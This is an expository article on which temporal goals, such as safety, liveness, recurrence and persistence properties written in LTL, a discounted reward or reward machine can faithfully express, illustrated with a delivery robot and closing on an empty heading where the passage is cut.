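# Which temporal goals a discounted reward can express: safety, liveness and reward machines

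## Goals over endless runs, and how a discounted reward scores them

A temporal goal is a requirement on how a system behaves over time, such as that some event never happens or that it keeps recurring forever. Computer scientists began studying such goals in the 1970s to prove that programs work correctly. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns to act by trial and error, usually expresses a goal through rewards instead. At each step the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it learns to make the total as large as it can. Most versions also discount the total, so each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a fixed percentage.

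A user who wants a learning algorithm to pursue a temporal goal therefore has to translate the goal into rewards. Usually, as Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, the user writes rewards for single transitions by hand, although the goal concerns the whole run. An example is always avoiding obstacles and reaching the targets in a given order. Only some goals can be translated faithfully, and this has little to do with how complicated a goal sounds.

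### A robot and its runs

Take a delivery robot in an office building with a hallway, a stairwell, a charger and some desks. Its owner might have four goals for it:

1. Never enter the stairwell.
2. Eventually deliver the parcel.
3. Return to the charger infinitely often.
4. Eventually stay parked for good.

Whether a robot satisfies a temporal goal depends on its whole history, not just its final state. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), discussing verifiable robots, says that a final-state goal specifies an outcome and leaves out the requirements on the way. A run, which some authors call a trace, is a history written as an infinite sequence s0, a0, s1, a1, … of states and the actions the agent takes in them. A prefix is a finite opening stretch of a run.

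Real robots do not run forever, but treating their runs as infinite sequences avoids many special cases in the theory. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) represents the run of a program that halts as an infinite sequence by repeating the final state forever, and the same method works for a switched-off robot.

A state may contain coordinates, battery voltage and the angle of every joint, but the goals mention only a few basic facts. Each state therefore gets a set of labels for the facts that are true in it. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) gives typical labels for a mobile robot, such as being in the lab or within wifi range. The delivery robot needs four labels: s (it is in the stairwell), d (it is handing over the parcel), c (it is at the charger) and p (it is parked). One possible run has the label sequence nothing, s, nothing,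 d, nothing, then c and p together forever. A goal is the set of label sequences that the owner would accept. Somebody must first decide what the labels mean, for example whether one wheel over the threshold counts as being in the stairwell.

### Four operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a compact language for such sets. Temporal logic entered computer science with Pnueli (1977), who argued that the prevalent notions of program correctness all came down to two: something holds throughout the execution, or something eventually comes about. LTL adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" (¬):

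- Next (○). The formula ○c is true at a step if the robot is at the charger one step later.
- Eventually (◇). The formula ◇d is true if the robot hands over the parcel now or at some later step.
- Always (□). The formula □¬s is true if the robot is outside the stairwell now and at every later step.
- Until (U). With h for "the robot is holding the parcel", the formula h U d is true if the robot hands over the parcel at some step and holds it at every step before that one.

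Many authors write X, F and G for the first three. A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. Next and until are enough to define the others, since ◇d is short for "true U d" and □¬s is short for ¬◇s. LTL uses the strong until, which requires the second condition to come true at some point. The formula h U d is true at step t if d is true at some step j ≥ t and h is true at every step from t to j − 1, so a robot that holds its parcel forever violates it.

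The first two robot goals are □¬s and ◇d. The other two each need a pair of operators, and the order of the pair matters. Returning to the charger infinitely often is □◇c, which means that at every step the robot is at the charger or will be later, so there is never a last step at the charger. Staying parked for good is ◇□p, which means that p holds at every step from some point on. A robot that alternates forever between charger and hallway satisfies □◇c but violates ◇□c. A robot that parks on the charger and never moves again also satisfies □◇c, because the formula does not require it to leave between steps at the charger. This may not be what the owner meant by "return".

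LTL's operators put steps in order but, as *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* notes, do not by themselves give durations in seconds. A delivery after a million steps satisfies ◇d as well as one after three.

### Safety and liveness

The robot's goals differ in how much a prefix can settle. The vocabulary for this goes back to Leslie Lamport, who in the 1970s was trying to prove the correctness of programs that run several processes at the same time. Such processes can interleave in too many ways to test them all. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided the properties to be proved into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. They generalise two older properties, partial correctness, which means that a program never stops with a wrong answer, and termination, which means that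 it does stop. Lamport (2024) later explained in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that he had to generalise because few multiprocess algorithms were supposed to stop at all. He took the names "safety" and "liveness" from Petri nets, a way of modelling concurrent systems.

Those first definitions were informal. Lamport made safety rigorous in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider did the same for liveness a year later. In their terms:

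- A goal is a safety property if every run that violates it has a prefix after which no continuation whatever satisfies the goal. The "bad thing" has happened at an identifiable point and is irremediable.
- A goal is a liveness property if every prefix, without exception, has at least one continuation that satisfies the goal.

Never entering the stairwell is a safety property, because the first step inside violates it permanently. The other three goals are liveness properties, because whatever the robot has done so far, it could still deliver the parcel, start recharging regularly, or park for good. Delivering the parcel is also a co-safety property, meaning that every successful run has a finite prefix that guarantees success. Here that prefix ends with the delivery, which nothing later can undo.

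*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the two definitions with a hypothetical monitor that reads a run one step at a time and tracks which verdicts are still possible. If a run violates a safety property, the monitor can rule out "satisfied" after finitely many steps. With a liveness property, it can never rule out "satisfied".

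The continuation in the definition of liveness need not be one the robot can actually produce. If the robot has dropped the parcel down a lift shaft, it can no longer deliver it, yet ◇d is still a liveness property because some sequence of labels containing d extends the prefix. The "good thing" also need not be a single event. Alpern and Schneider give the example of starvation freedom, which requires a process to make progress infinitely often, so the good thing is an endless collection of events. The charger goal has the same form, and no single visit achieves it. Many goals are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, h U d forbids letting go of the parcel early and also requires a delivery.

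### Policies and discounted returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent produces runs by acting in an environment, and the standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a start state and a table of probabilities P(s, a, s′), each giving the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. For example, if the floor next to the stairs is slippery, the action "go on" might take the robot further down the hallway with probability 0.95 and into the stairwell with probability 0.05. The learner typically does not know these probabilities and has to learn about them by trying actions.

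A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the general form that Alur and colleagues use, it takes the whole finite run so far and returns a probability for each action. A positional policy uses only the latest state. The policy and the MDP together determine the probability of every prefix, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For example, a robot that always chooses "go on" gets past two such slippery spots with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. The probabilities of prefixes determine the probability of every set of runs that an LTL formula can describe, so a natural score for a policy on a temporal goal is the probability that its run satisfies the goal.

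Reward gives a policy another score. A reward function attaches a number to each transition, and a reward machine, a more flexible device, lets that number depend on a finite memory too. If the rewards along a run are r0, r1, r2 and so on, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the discounted return of the run is

G = r0 + γ·r1 + γ²·r2 + γ³·r3 + …

and the score of the policy is the expected value of G. Without the discount, the sum would often be useless on endless runs. A robot that earns 1 at every step and a robot that earns 1 at every other step both collect an infinite total. With γ = 0.9, the first has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and the second, if it starts with a paid step, 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26. There is a practical attraction as well. For discounted rewards, according to Alur and colleagues, researchers have learning algorithms that provably converge, and some with guarantees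 on how many samples they need. The most common way to learn a goal written in logic is therefore to turn it into a reward first.

Suppose the owner sets a reward of 10 for the delivery, −5 for each step in the stairwell and 1 for each step at the charger, with γ = 0.9. The robot passes through the stairwell at step 1, delivers at step 3 and stays at the charger from step 5 onwards. The stairwell contributes −5 × 0.9 = −4.5 and the delivery contributes 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. The charger contributes 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁶ + … = 0.9⁵/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 5.90. The return is the sum of these, about 8.69.

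On another run, the robot takes the longer route and stays in the hallway. It delivers at step 10 and reaches the charger at step 12, for a return of about 3.49 + 2.82 = 6.31. If sitting on the charger counts as being parked, this run satisfies all four goals. The run through the stairwell has a higher return even though it violates one of them.

Changing the penalty from −5 to −8 would lower the value of the run through the stairwell to about 5.99 and put the two runs in the right order. But that fixes only one pair, and the goal □¬s divides all of the infinitely many runs into acceptable and unacceptable. The reward also ranks earlier deliveries higher, a preference the owner never stated. A delivery at step 3 is worth 7.29 and a delivery at step 100 is worth less than 0.0003, although both satisfy ◇d equally.

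### How much the future can still change

The far future hardly counts in a discounted return, and it is possible to say exactly how little. Let every reward lie between r_min and r_max, and take two runs with the same rewards at their first t steps, that is, at steps 0 to t − 1. Subtract one return from the other. The first t terms cancel. At each later step k the two rewards differ by at most r_max − r_min, and the discount shrinks that difference by the factor γ^k. So the returns differ by at most

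(r_max − r_min) · (γ^t + γ^(t+1) + γ^(t+2) + …) = (r_max − r_min) · γ^t / (1 − γ).

No smaller bound would do for arbitrary reward sequences, since one run might earn r_max at every remaining step and the other r_min. With rewards between 0 and 1, the most that everything from step t onwards can change is:

| Steps already behind the agent (t) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
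| 10 | 3.49 | 90.4 |
| 100 | 0.00027 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | about 2 × 10^−45 | 0.0043 |

How quickly the return settles depends heavily on γ. After 100 steps, the return is almost final at γ = 0.9, while at γ = 0.99 more than a third of its original range is still open. The possible change falls below 0.01 after 66 steps at γ = 0.9 and after 917 steps at γ = 0.99. But for any fixed γ below 1 and any positive margin, there is a step after which no event can change the return by more than that margin.

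After finitely many steps, the monitor can always refute a false claim that the return is at least some value v, or a false claim that it is at most v. This is why Boker and colleagues, who extend safety and co-safety from yes-or-no goals to numerical scores, class the discounted sum as both.

The charger goal is different because it depends entirely on the distant part of the run, which discounting makes nearly worthless. Suppose two robots do exactly the same things for 1,000 steps, after which one keeps visiting the charger every tenth step and the other never visits it again. The first satisfies □◇c and the second violates it. At γ = 0.99, no reward function with values between 0 and 1 can make their returns differ by more than 0.0043. Changing the first 1,000 steps of either run could change its return by dozens of points without affecting whether it satisfies □◇c. An agent that truly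 maximises its return would still act on a difference of 0.0043, so the small size of the difference does not settle whether a discounted reward can express the goal.

### The reward hypothesis

Whether a reward can express such goals matters well beyond robots because of the reward hypothesis, which the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton put forward. It states that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, describe it as a background assumption of the whole field. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that if the hypothesis is true, and if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as the AI pioneer John McCarthy held, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough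 to build artificial intelligence.

The claim is disputed. Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, argue that it fails because no single reward on current transitions can express tasks with several objectives, risk-averse tasks or a class they call modal tasks. Bowling and colleagues work out the conditions that a set of preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or rejecting it. They also interpret "total" broadly, allowing discounting to vary between transitions or be absent. On that reading, a goal that an ordinary discounted reward cannot express would not by itself refute Sutton's claim, but it would count against the form of reward that most reinforcement learning uses. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, recommend treating reward as one of several languages for goals and asking which goals each language can express.

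The robot's owner can make that question concrete by asking which of four goals a discounted reward can express. Each goal is only a few symbols long in LTL, but the discounted sum gives the distant future almost no weight.

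## How to classify a goal by what a finite stretch of behaviour can settle

Before choosing any reward, the robot's owner can sort the four goals by what a prefix can prove about them. Three questions do most of the work:

1. Does every violating run have a prefix after which violation is certain? If so, the goal is a safety property.
2. Does every satisfying run have a prefix after which satisfaction is certain? If so, the goal is a co-safety property.
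3. If both answers are no, does the goal ask for something to happen infinitely often, or to hold from some point on? These are recurrence and persistence goals, and they are harder to check.

A goal is a safety property only if every run that violates it has a finite prefix that proves the violation. The goal h U d, holding the parcel until delivery, does not meet this condition. If a robot drops the parcel in the hallway, the run up to the drop proves the violation. But a robot that holds the parcel forever without delivering it also violates the goal, and no prefix of that run proves it. h U d is a co-safety property, because every successful run has a prefix ending with the delivery, which proves success.

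Some goals pass both tests, such as delivering by step 3. According to *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025), these are exactly the goals that LTL can express with "next" as the only temporal operator, so they depend only on a fixed number of opening steps. To see why, suppose such a goal had undecided prefixes of every length. Each step allows only finitely many combinations of labels, so there would be an infinite run whose prefixes were all undecided, and its success or failure would never become certain.

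### The ghost monitor

The monitor that Boker and colleagues use makes these questions easier to answer. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç call it a ghost monitor in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023). It rules out the verdict "satisfied" or "violated" as soon as no continuation of the prefix could lead to that verdict.

The monitor rules out "satisfied" for □¬s at the first step in the stairwell, and "violated" for ◇d at the delivery. Until then, both verdicts remain possible. It never rules out either verdict for □◇c, because whatever the robot has done so far, it could spend the rest of time on the charger or never go near it again. The same is true of ◇□p.

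Both ◇d (eventually make a delivery) and □◇c (return to the charger infinitely often) are liveness properties, so no finite stretch of behaviour can make failure certain. They differ in whether success can become certain. An observer can see the robot make a delivery at a definite step, which settles ◇d, but can never see that it has succeeded or failed at returning to the charger infinitely often.

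### Open, closed and dense sets of runs

Topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with nearness and limits, has older names for these classes. It needs a distance between runs, and *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) uses 2^(−j), where j is the first step at which two runs differ. Runs that differ from the start are at distance 1, and runs that first differ at step 10 are at distance 1/1,024. A sequence of runs converges to a limit if its members agree with the limit on longer and longer prefixes. The discounted return is continuous in this distance, so runs that are close enough have nearly equal returns.

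A set of runs is closed if it contains the limits of all its converging sequences. The safety properties are exactly the closed sets. If every run in a converging sequence avoids the stairwell, so does the limit, because each step of the limit also occurs in some run of the sequence. The goal ◇d is not closed. Suppose the robot first delivers at step 1 in the first run, at step 2 in the second, and so on. Every run satisfies ◇d, but the sequence converges to a run in which the robot never delivers.

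A set is open if each of its runs has some prefix whose continuations all lie in the set, so the open sets are the co-safety properties. A set is dense if it contains runs arbitrarily close to every run, and the dense sets are the liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider credit this description of safety and liveness to Gordon Plotkin.

The set of runs that satisfy □◇c is neither open nor closed. Any prefix can be followed by infinitely many charger visits or by none, so both the set and its complement are dense. A dense closed set contains every run, because every run is a limit of its members. Some runs satisfy □◇c and others violate it, so neither the set nor its complement is closed. Since a set is open only if its complement is closed, the set is not open either. By the same argument, the only goal that is both a safety and a liveness property is the trivial one that every run satisfies.

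### Recurrence and persistence

Manna and Pnueli arrange goals in a hierarchy, which later authors call the safety-progress hierarchy. They start from a test that a finite prefix either passes or fails, such as "the last step is at the charger", and ask how many prefixes of the run have to pass:

- all of them, for a safety property;
- at least one, for a co-safety property, which they call a guarantee property;
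- infinitely many, for a recurrence property;
- all but finitely many, for a persistence property.

The charger goal is a recurrence property and parking for good is a persistence property. Negation swaps the two, since a robot that does not return to the charger infinitely often eventually stays away for good. A recurrence goal is also equivalent to an infinite list of co-safety goals. The robot satisfies □◇c if it visits the charger at least once, at least twice, at least three times and so on. A finite prefix can confirm any one of these goals but never the whole list. In topological terms, a recurrence property is an intersection of countably many open sets, and a persistence property is a union of countably many closed sets.

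The hierarchy is nested, unlike the division into safety and liveness. Every safety or co-safety property is also both a recurrence property and a persistence property, for a suitable test. For ◇d, the test is "a delivery has happened by now". If the robot ever delivers, all but finitely many prefixes pass, so infinitely many do.

Two more classes come from combining these with "and", "or" and "not". Combinations of safety and co-safety goals are obligation properties. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) gives the example ◇a ∧ □b, which has the same form as delivering the parcel and never entering the stairwell. A prefix that includes a step in the stairwell refutes that goal. A run that avoids the stairwell but never delivers also violates it, but no prefix of that run can show this. Combinations of recurrence and persistence goals are reactivity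 properties, which cover all of LTL. Manna and Pnueli state the theorem that every LTL formula is equivalent to a list of requirements, each of the form "p infinitely often, or q from some point on", where p and q are tests on the prefix so far.

The four basic classes are still used to specify goals. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (De Giacomo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses two logics in which the user writes a formula about finite prefixes and then specifies whether all, some, infinitely many or all but finitely many prefixes must satisfy it. Both logics can express exactly what LTL can.

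### Splitting a goal into safety and liveness

Many goals combine a prohibition with a task. Alpern and Schneider proved that every goal is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and their proof shows how to construct the two properties.

Let P be the goal. Its safety closure, S, is the set of runs whose prefixes can all still be continued into a run in P. It is the smallest safety property that contains P. Now let L contain every run in P together with every run outside S. Then:

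- L is a liveness property. Take any prefix. If some continuation leads into P, that continuation is in L. If none does, every continuation is outside S, and so is in L as well.
- The runs in both S and L are exactly those in P, because the other runs in L are outside S.

Suppose the owner wants no delivery before pickup, and eventually a delivery. Let k mean that the robot picks up the parcel. The first requirement is ¬d W k, where W is the weak until, or "unless". This rules out any delivery before the first pickup but doesn't require a pickup. The whole goal is (¬d W k) ∧ ◇d.

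A run is in the closure if each of its prefixes can be extended to a run that satisfies the goal. This is impossible once the robot has delivered something before any pickup. From every other prefix, the robot can pick up the parcel, if it has not already, and then deliver it. So the closure is ¬d W k, the ordering rule on its own. Under the recipe, L consists of the runs that satisfy the goal and the runs that break the ordering rule. A run can break that rule only by delivering too early, so it still contains a delivery. L therefore contains exactly the runs with a delivery at some point, and the liveness part is ◇d.

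The recipe sometimes returns an unexpected liveness part. For h U d, the safety part is h W d, "hold the parcel unless you deliver it". The recipe gives "eventually deliver or let go of the parcel" as the liveness part, although ◇d, "eventually deliver the parcel", would also work. This is because the recipe produces the largest L whose intersection with the closure is the original goal, and a smaller L may read more naturally.

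Splitting a goal into liveness properties alone gives no information about the goal. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every goal is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided there are at least two states. For example, □¬s is the intersection of "never enter the stairwell, or eventually stay at the charger forever" and "never enter the stairwell, or eventually stay away from the charger forever". Each is a liveness property because any prefix can be continued so that the second half holds. A robot that has entered the stairwell would have to satisfy both second halves, which is impossible. Plotkin was unhappy with the definition of liveness for a related reason, that the intersection of two liveness properties may not be a liveness property.

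### Automata that read endless runs

An omega-automaton represents a goal as a finite-state machine. It begins in a single start state and updates its state at each step by reading that step's labels. It is deterministic if the current state and the labels always determine the next state. An acceptance condition specifies which infinite runs satisfy the goal.

In a Büchi automaton, some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a run if it visits at least one accepting state infinitely often. For □◇b, where b is any basic fact, two states are enough: "yes", which is accepting, and "no", which is not. The automaton starts in "no". At each step, it goes to "yes" if b is true and to "no" if b is false. If b holds at steps 1 and 3 and never again, the automaton visits "yes" only twice and rejects the run. If b holds at every hundredth step, it visits "yes" infinitely often and accepts.

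Deterministic Büchi automata recognise only recurrence goals, so none recognises the persistence goal ◇□b. If one did, steps with b would eventually bring it to an accepting state, because a run with b forever satisfies the goal. After one step without b, further steps with b would bring it to an accepting state again. Repeating this forever would produce a run that the automaton accepts, although b fails infinitely often.

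One way around this limit is to use a Rabin automaton, which has a richer acceptance condition, a list of pairs of state sets (B, G). It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits B only finitely often and G infinitely often. The two-state machine above recognises ◇□b if it has the single pair B = {no}, G = {yes}. Deterministic Rabin automata can recognise every omega-regular goal (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018, *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*).

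The other way is to keep the Büchi condition and make the automaton nondeterministic. It may then have several possible next states, and it accepts a run if at least one sequence of choices is accepting. Nondeterministic Büchi automata also cover all omega-regular goals, but Hahn and colleagues point out that a policy cannot always choose correctly, because the right choice may depend on what happens later.

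Limit-deterministic Büchi automata restrict the guessing. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a version whose states are divided into an initial part and an accepting part, with all accepting states in the second. The automaton can jump from the initial part to the accepting part without reading a step. After the jump it is deterministic and can never go back. For ◇□b, the automaton waits in an initial state, whatever it reads, and at some moment jumps to an accepting state. It stays there while b holds and moves to a dead state at the first step without b. If b holds from some point on, a jump after the last step without b succeeds. Otherwise every jump fails. These automata also cover all omega-regular goals, and Hahn and colleagues build their rewards from them.

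### Computing the safety closure

Once a goal is a Büchi automaton, finding its safety closure is a short exercise on the graph of states:

1. Find the accepting states that lie on a cycle, so that the automaton can return to them again and again.
2. Keep these states and all states from which the automaton can reach one of them. Delete the others.
3. Make every remaining state accepting.

The new automaton accepts a run if it can read the run forever without entering a deleted state. For the pickup goal, the original automaton has four states: waiting for the pickup, carrying, done, and a dead state for early deliveries. Only "done" is accepting, and it loops to itself. The automaton can reach "done" from "waiting" and "carrying" but not from the dead state, so only the dead state is deleted. The new automaton also accepts runs in which the robot waits forever or carries the parcel forever,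 as ¬d W k allows.

Both states remain in the automaton for □◇b, so the closure accepts every run. This confirms that the goal is a liveness property. A goal is a safety property if it equals its closure.

*QuAK* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how to compute the closure of an automaton with numbers on its transitions. The method gives each transition the best value still attainable from the state it leads to, and it runs in polynomial time. Checking whether the goal is a safety property then requires comparing the closure with the original, which can be much harder. For the numerical generalisation of Büchi automata, this check is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. For goals in LTL, Spot, a software library for temporal logic and automata, has a function that returns a formula's class in Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy.

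### Requests and deadlines

Small changes in wording can move a goal to another class. Let r mean that someone in the office makes a request of the robot, and g that the robot grants one. "Every request is eventually followed by a grant", □(r → ◇g), is a recurrence goal because it requires infinitely many moments at which no request is pending. The monitor can never rule out either verdict, since a late grant can still come and a new request can always go unanswered.

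Adding a deadline of five steps turns the goal into a safety property, because the goal is certain to be violated once a request has gone five steps without a grant. But no deadline gives a goal equivalent to the original. A robot that takes one step to grant the first request, two for the second, three for the third and so on grants every request, but it eventually misses any fixed deadline.

Manna and Pnueli also discuss the looser requirement that there be infinitely many grants if there are infinitely many requests. This is a reactivity goal, and it lets the robot ignore any finite number of requests. They warn against relying on that freedom, since no program can wait to see whether the requests will go on forever, so a sensible program tries to answer them all.

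They recommend using the classes as a checklist because people tend to leave requirements out of specifications. Their example is a specification that forbids two processes from using a shared resource at the same time but omits the requirement that each gets its turn. A program that never lets either process use the resource satisfies this specification. Similarly, a robot that never leaves its charger satisfies □¬s.

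In the table, the class is the lowest one that fits, and the last column shows whether every prefix can still lead to success.

| Goal | Formula | Class | Liveness property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter the stairwell | □¬s | safety | no |
| Deliver by step 3 | d ∨ ○d ∨ ○○d ∨ ○○○d | safety and co-safety | no |
| Eventually deliver | ◇d | co-safety | yes |
| No delivery before pickup, and eventually a delivery | (¬d W k) ∧ ◇d | co-safety | no |
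| Eventually deliver and never enter the stairwell | ◇d ∧ □¬s | obligation | no |
| Return to the charger infinitely often | □◇c | recurrence | yes |
| The same, and never enter the stairwell | □◇c ∧ □¬s | recurrence | no |
| Eventually stay parked for good | ◇□p | persistence | yes |
| Grant every request within five steps | □(r → (g ∨ ○g ∨ … ∨ ○○○○○g)) | safety | no |
| Grant every request eventually | □(r → ◇g) | recurrence | yes |
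| If requests never stop, grants never stop | □◇r → □◇g | reactivity | yes |

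## What it takes for a reward to express a goal

Published results on whether a discounted reward can express even a simple safety property are compatible, although they seem to disagree. Suppose the robot's owner sets a penalty of 1 for every step in the stairwell and no other rewards. The maximum return is then 0, and the runs that reach it are exactly those that satisfy □¬s. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward, even one with unlimited memory, faithfully translates goals of this form. Both results hold because a penalty that identifies the right runs may still not identify the right policy when chance plays a part.

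Researchers use at least seven standards for deciding whether a reward expresses a goal. In the definitions below, φ is the goal and G(ρ) is the discounted return of a run ρ. For a policy π, J_R(π) is the expected return and J_φ(π) is the probability that a run of π satisfies φ.

The standards would all agree if G(ρ) were 1 for satisfying runs and 0 for the rest, because J_R(π) would then equal J_φ(π). The owner can arrange this for a goal with a deadline, such as delivering by step 3. With γ = 0.9, a reward machine that counts steps can cancel the discount by giving a reward of 1, 1.11, 1.23 or 1.37 for a first delivery at step 0, 1, 2 or 3. Without a deadline, the rewards would have to grow without limit, so for most goals researchers use a weaker standard.

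### Comparing single runs

One standard requires the highest-return runs to be exactly the satisfying runs:

G(ρ) = max G if and only if ρ satisfies φ.

The stairwell penalty meets this standard, which a discounted reward can meet only for safety properties. A reward of 1 for the first delivery does not meet it for ◇d, because earlier deliveries have higher returns.

A looser standard requires only a threshold η that separates the two groups of runs:

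G(ρ) ≥ η if and only if ρ satisfies φ.

Any reward that meets the first standard also meets this one, with η equal to the maximum return. The reverse is not true. If the robot earns 1 for each step at the charger, with γ = 0.9, and the goal is a return of at least 1, satisfying runs have returns anywhere from 1 to 10. *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2010) proves that no omega-automaton recognises this goal, and that some omega-regular goals cannot be expressed by any threshold on a discounted return. The choice of inequality also matters. If satisfying runs must have a return strictly above η, a reward of 1 for the first delivery expresses ◇d, with η = 0.

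Chatterjee and colleagues also define a threshold as isolated if no run's return falls within some gap around it. Small errors in the rewards then leave the goal unchanged. The threshold of 0 for the stairwell penalty is not isolated, since a single step in the stairwell at step 44 lowers the return by less than 0.01.

Suppose the highest-return runs are exactly those that satisfy the goal, and some policy satisfies the goal with probability 1. That policy earns the maximum return with certainty, and any other policy with the same expected return must also satisfy the goal with probability 1. The optimal policies are therefore exactly the ones that do so. This argument does not apply if no policy satisfies the goal with probability 1.

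### The best policy in a known environment

Someone who already has a model of the building, including all its probabilities, needs the reward to work only there. For a known environment M, the standard is that every policy with the highest J_R also has the highest J_φ:

Opt_R(M) ⊆ Opt_φ(M).

Here Opt_R(M) is the set of policies that maximise expected return, and Opt_φ(M) is the set of policies that maximise the probability of satisfying the goal. The reverse inclusion is not required, so if several policies maximise this probability, the reward may favour the fastest of them, but it must not favour a policy with a lower probability of success.

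Suppose the robot has two routes to a desk. On the shortcut, it delivers at step 3 with probability 0.95, but with probability 0.05 it slips, falls downstairs and never delivers. On the long way, it always delivers at step 10. The long way is therefore better for ◇d, which it satisfies with probability 1. With a reward of 1 for the delivery and γ = 0.9, however, the shortcut has the higher expected return, 0.69 against 0.35. At γ = 0.995, the long way has the higher expected return, 0.951 against 0.936. An owner who knows the slip probability can work out that any γ above about 0.993 ranks the long way first.

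With enough memory, a reward can meet this standard for every omega-regular goal. As Hahn and colleagues note, once the environment is combined with a suitable automaton, some positional policy achieves the highest possible probability of satisfying the goal. The owner can compute that policy and penalize each deviation from it by 1. This makes the standard rather weak, because the owner has to solve the problem before writing the reward. Without memory, a reward cannot always meet even this standard, as *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows for long-run averages.

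### All transition probabilities at once

A learner that does not know the probabilities needs a reward that works whatever they are. Alur and colleagues call this an optimality-preserving translation. It is a computable function F that takes the states S, actions A, start state s0, labels L and goal φ, and produces a reward R, including its discount factor. For every table of transition probabilities P, it must satisfy

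Opt_R(M) ⊆ Opt_φ(M), where R = F(S, A, s0, L, φ) and M = (S, A, s0, P, L).

The inclusion is the same as before. In a known environment, the owner chooses the reward after seeing P, but here the owner has to choose it first, so it must work for every P.

If the shortcut has slip probability q, the long route has the higher return only when γ⁷ > 1 − q. At γ = 0.995, this requires q to be above about 0.034. If the real slip probability is 0.01, the shortcut has a return of 0.975 against 0.951, so the robot takes the wrong route. Raising γ lowers this threshold but does not remove it. Other ways of rewarding deliveries do not help, since Alur and colleagues' impossibility result covers every discounted reward for ◇d as well.

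The translation cannot use the transition probabilities P because the learner doesn't know them. In Alur and colleagues' model, the learner has a simulator, which may be the robot itself. The learner can only return it to the start, or take an action and observe the next state. If the learner knew P, standard planning algorithms could compute the best policy from the logical formula without a reward.

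Estimating P first does not solve the problem either. With a slip probability of 0.01, the robot has a 37% chance of crossing the slippery spot 100 times without falling. No amount of practice can rule out every smaller slip probability, which may require a higher γ.

Partial knowledge of the probabilities can help. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) assumes that all probabilities are fractions and that the learner knows a bound on their denominators. This gives a minimum gap between the best policies and all others. If the owner knew that the slip probability was a whole-number percentage, they would know it was either 0 or at least 0.01, and γ = 0.999 would work in either case.

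Many published guarantees lie between the two standards. They describe a family of rewards with an adjustable parameter and prove that, for each environment, some setting works. For example, *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) proves that, for a given environment and automaton, every parameter value above some ζ0 < 1 gives the right optimal policies. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a similar scheme, with a reward r in accepting states and discount factors that depend on r. Alur and colleagues point out that the safe range of the parameter depends on P in both kinds of scheme. In practice, users choose a value close to 1 and hope it is high enough.

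### One machine for every environment

An owner with robots in several buildings would like to write one reward that works in all of them. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) argue that rewards are good for controlling an agent but hard to use for describing behaviour independently of the environment.

An abstract reward machine reads only labels. At each step, its current state and the labels that are true determine its next state and the reward. A machine for ◇d might have the states "waiting" and "done", and give a reward of 1 when it first reads d. It can run in any building that has the label d. An environment-specific machine can also read the environment's states and actions, so it can reward a move from one particular corridor tile to the next. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) defines "reward machine" as a machine that reads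 labels, while *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* uses the term for machines that read whole transitions.

The corresponding standard requires a single abstract machine R such that

Opt_R(M) ⊆ Opt_φ(M) for every labelled environment M.

Such a machine is also an optimality-preserving translation that gives the same output for every environment. The converse fails for long-run average rewards. Alur and colleagues prove that no single abstract machine works for □◇b in every environment, but *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* constructs a suitable machine for each set of states and actions.

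The choice of standard also explains another apparent conflict with the 2024 result. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) states that reward machines cannot express requirements over infinite sequences and are only as expressive as regular expressions, which describe patterns in finite sequences. This is true of the patterns that can trigger a reward, because each reward depends on a finite prefix of the sequence. The 2024 result is about which policies have the highest long-run average reward, which depends on infinitely many rewards.

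For discounted rewards, the abstract standard requires all satisfying runs to have the same return, at least among runs that end in a repeating cycle, which a finite environment can force. Suppose two such runs had different returns. Then there is an environment where one action leads to the lower-return run for certain, while the other leads to the higher-return run with probability p and otherwise to a violating run. The first action is better for the goal whenever p is below 1, but the second has the higher expected return if p is close enough to 1. A similar argument shows that all violating runs must have the same return too. The expected return then rises with the probability of success, as it does for "deliver by step 3".

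### Policies that are nearly optimal

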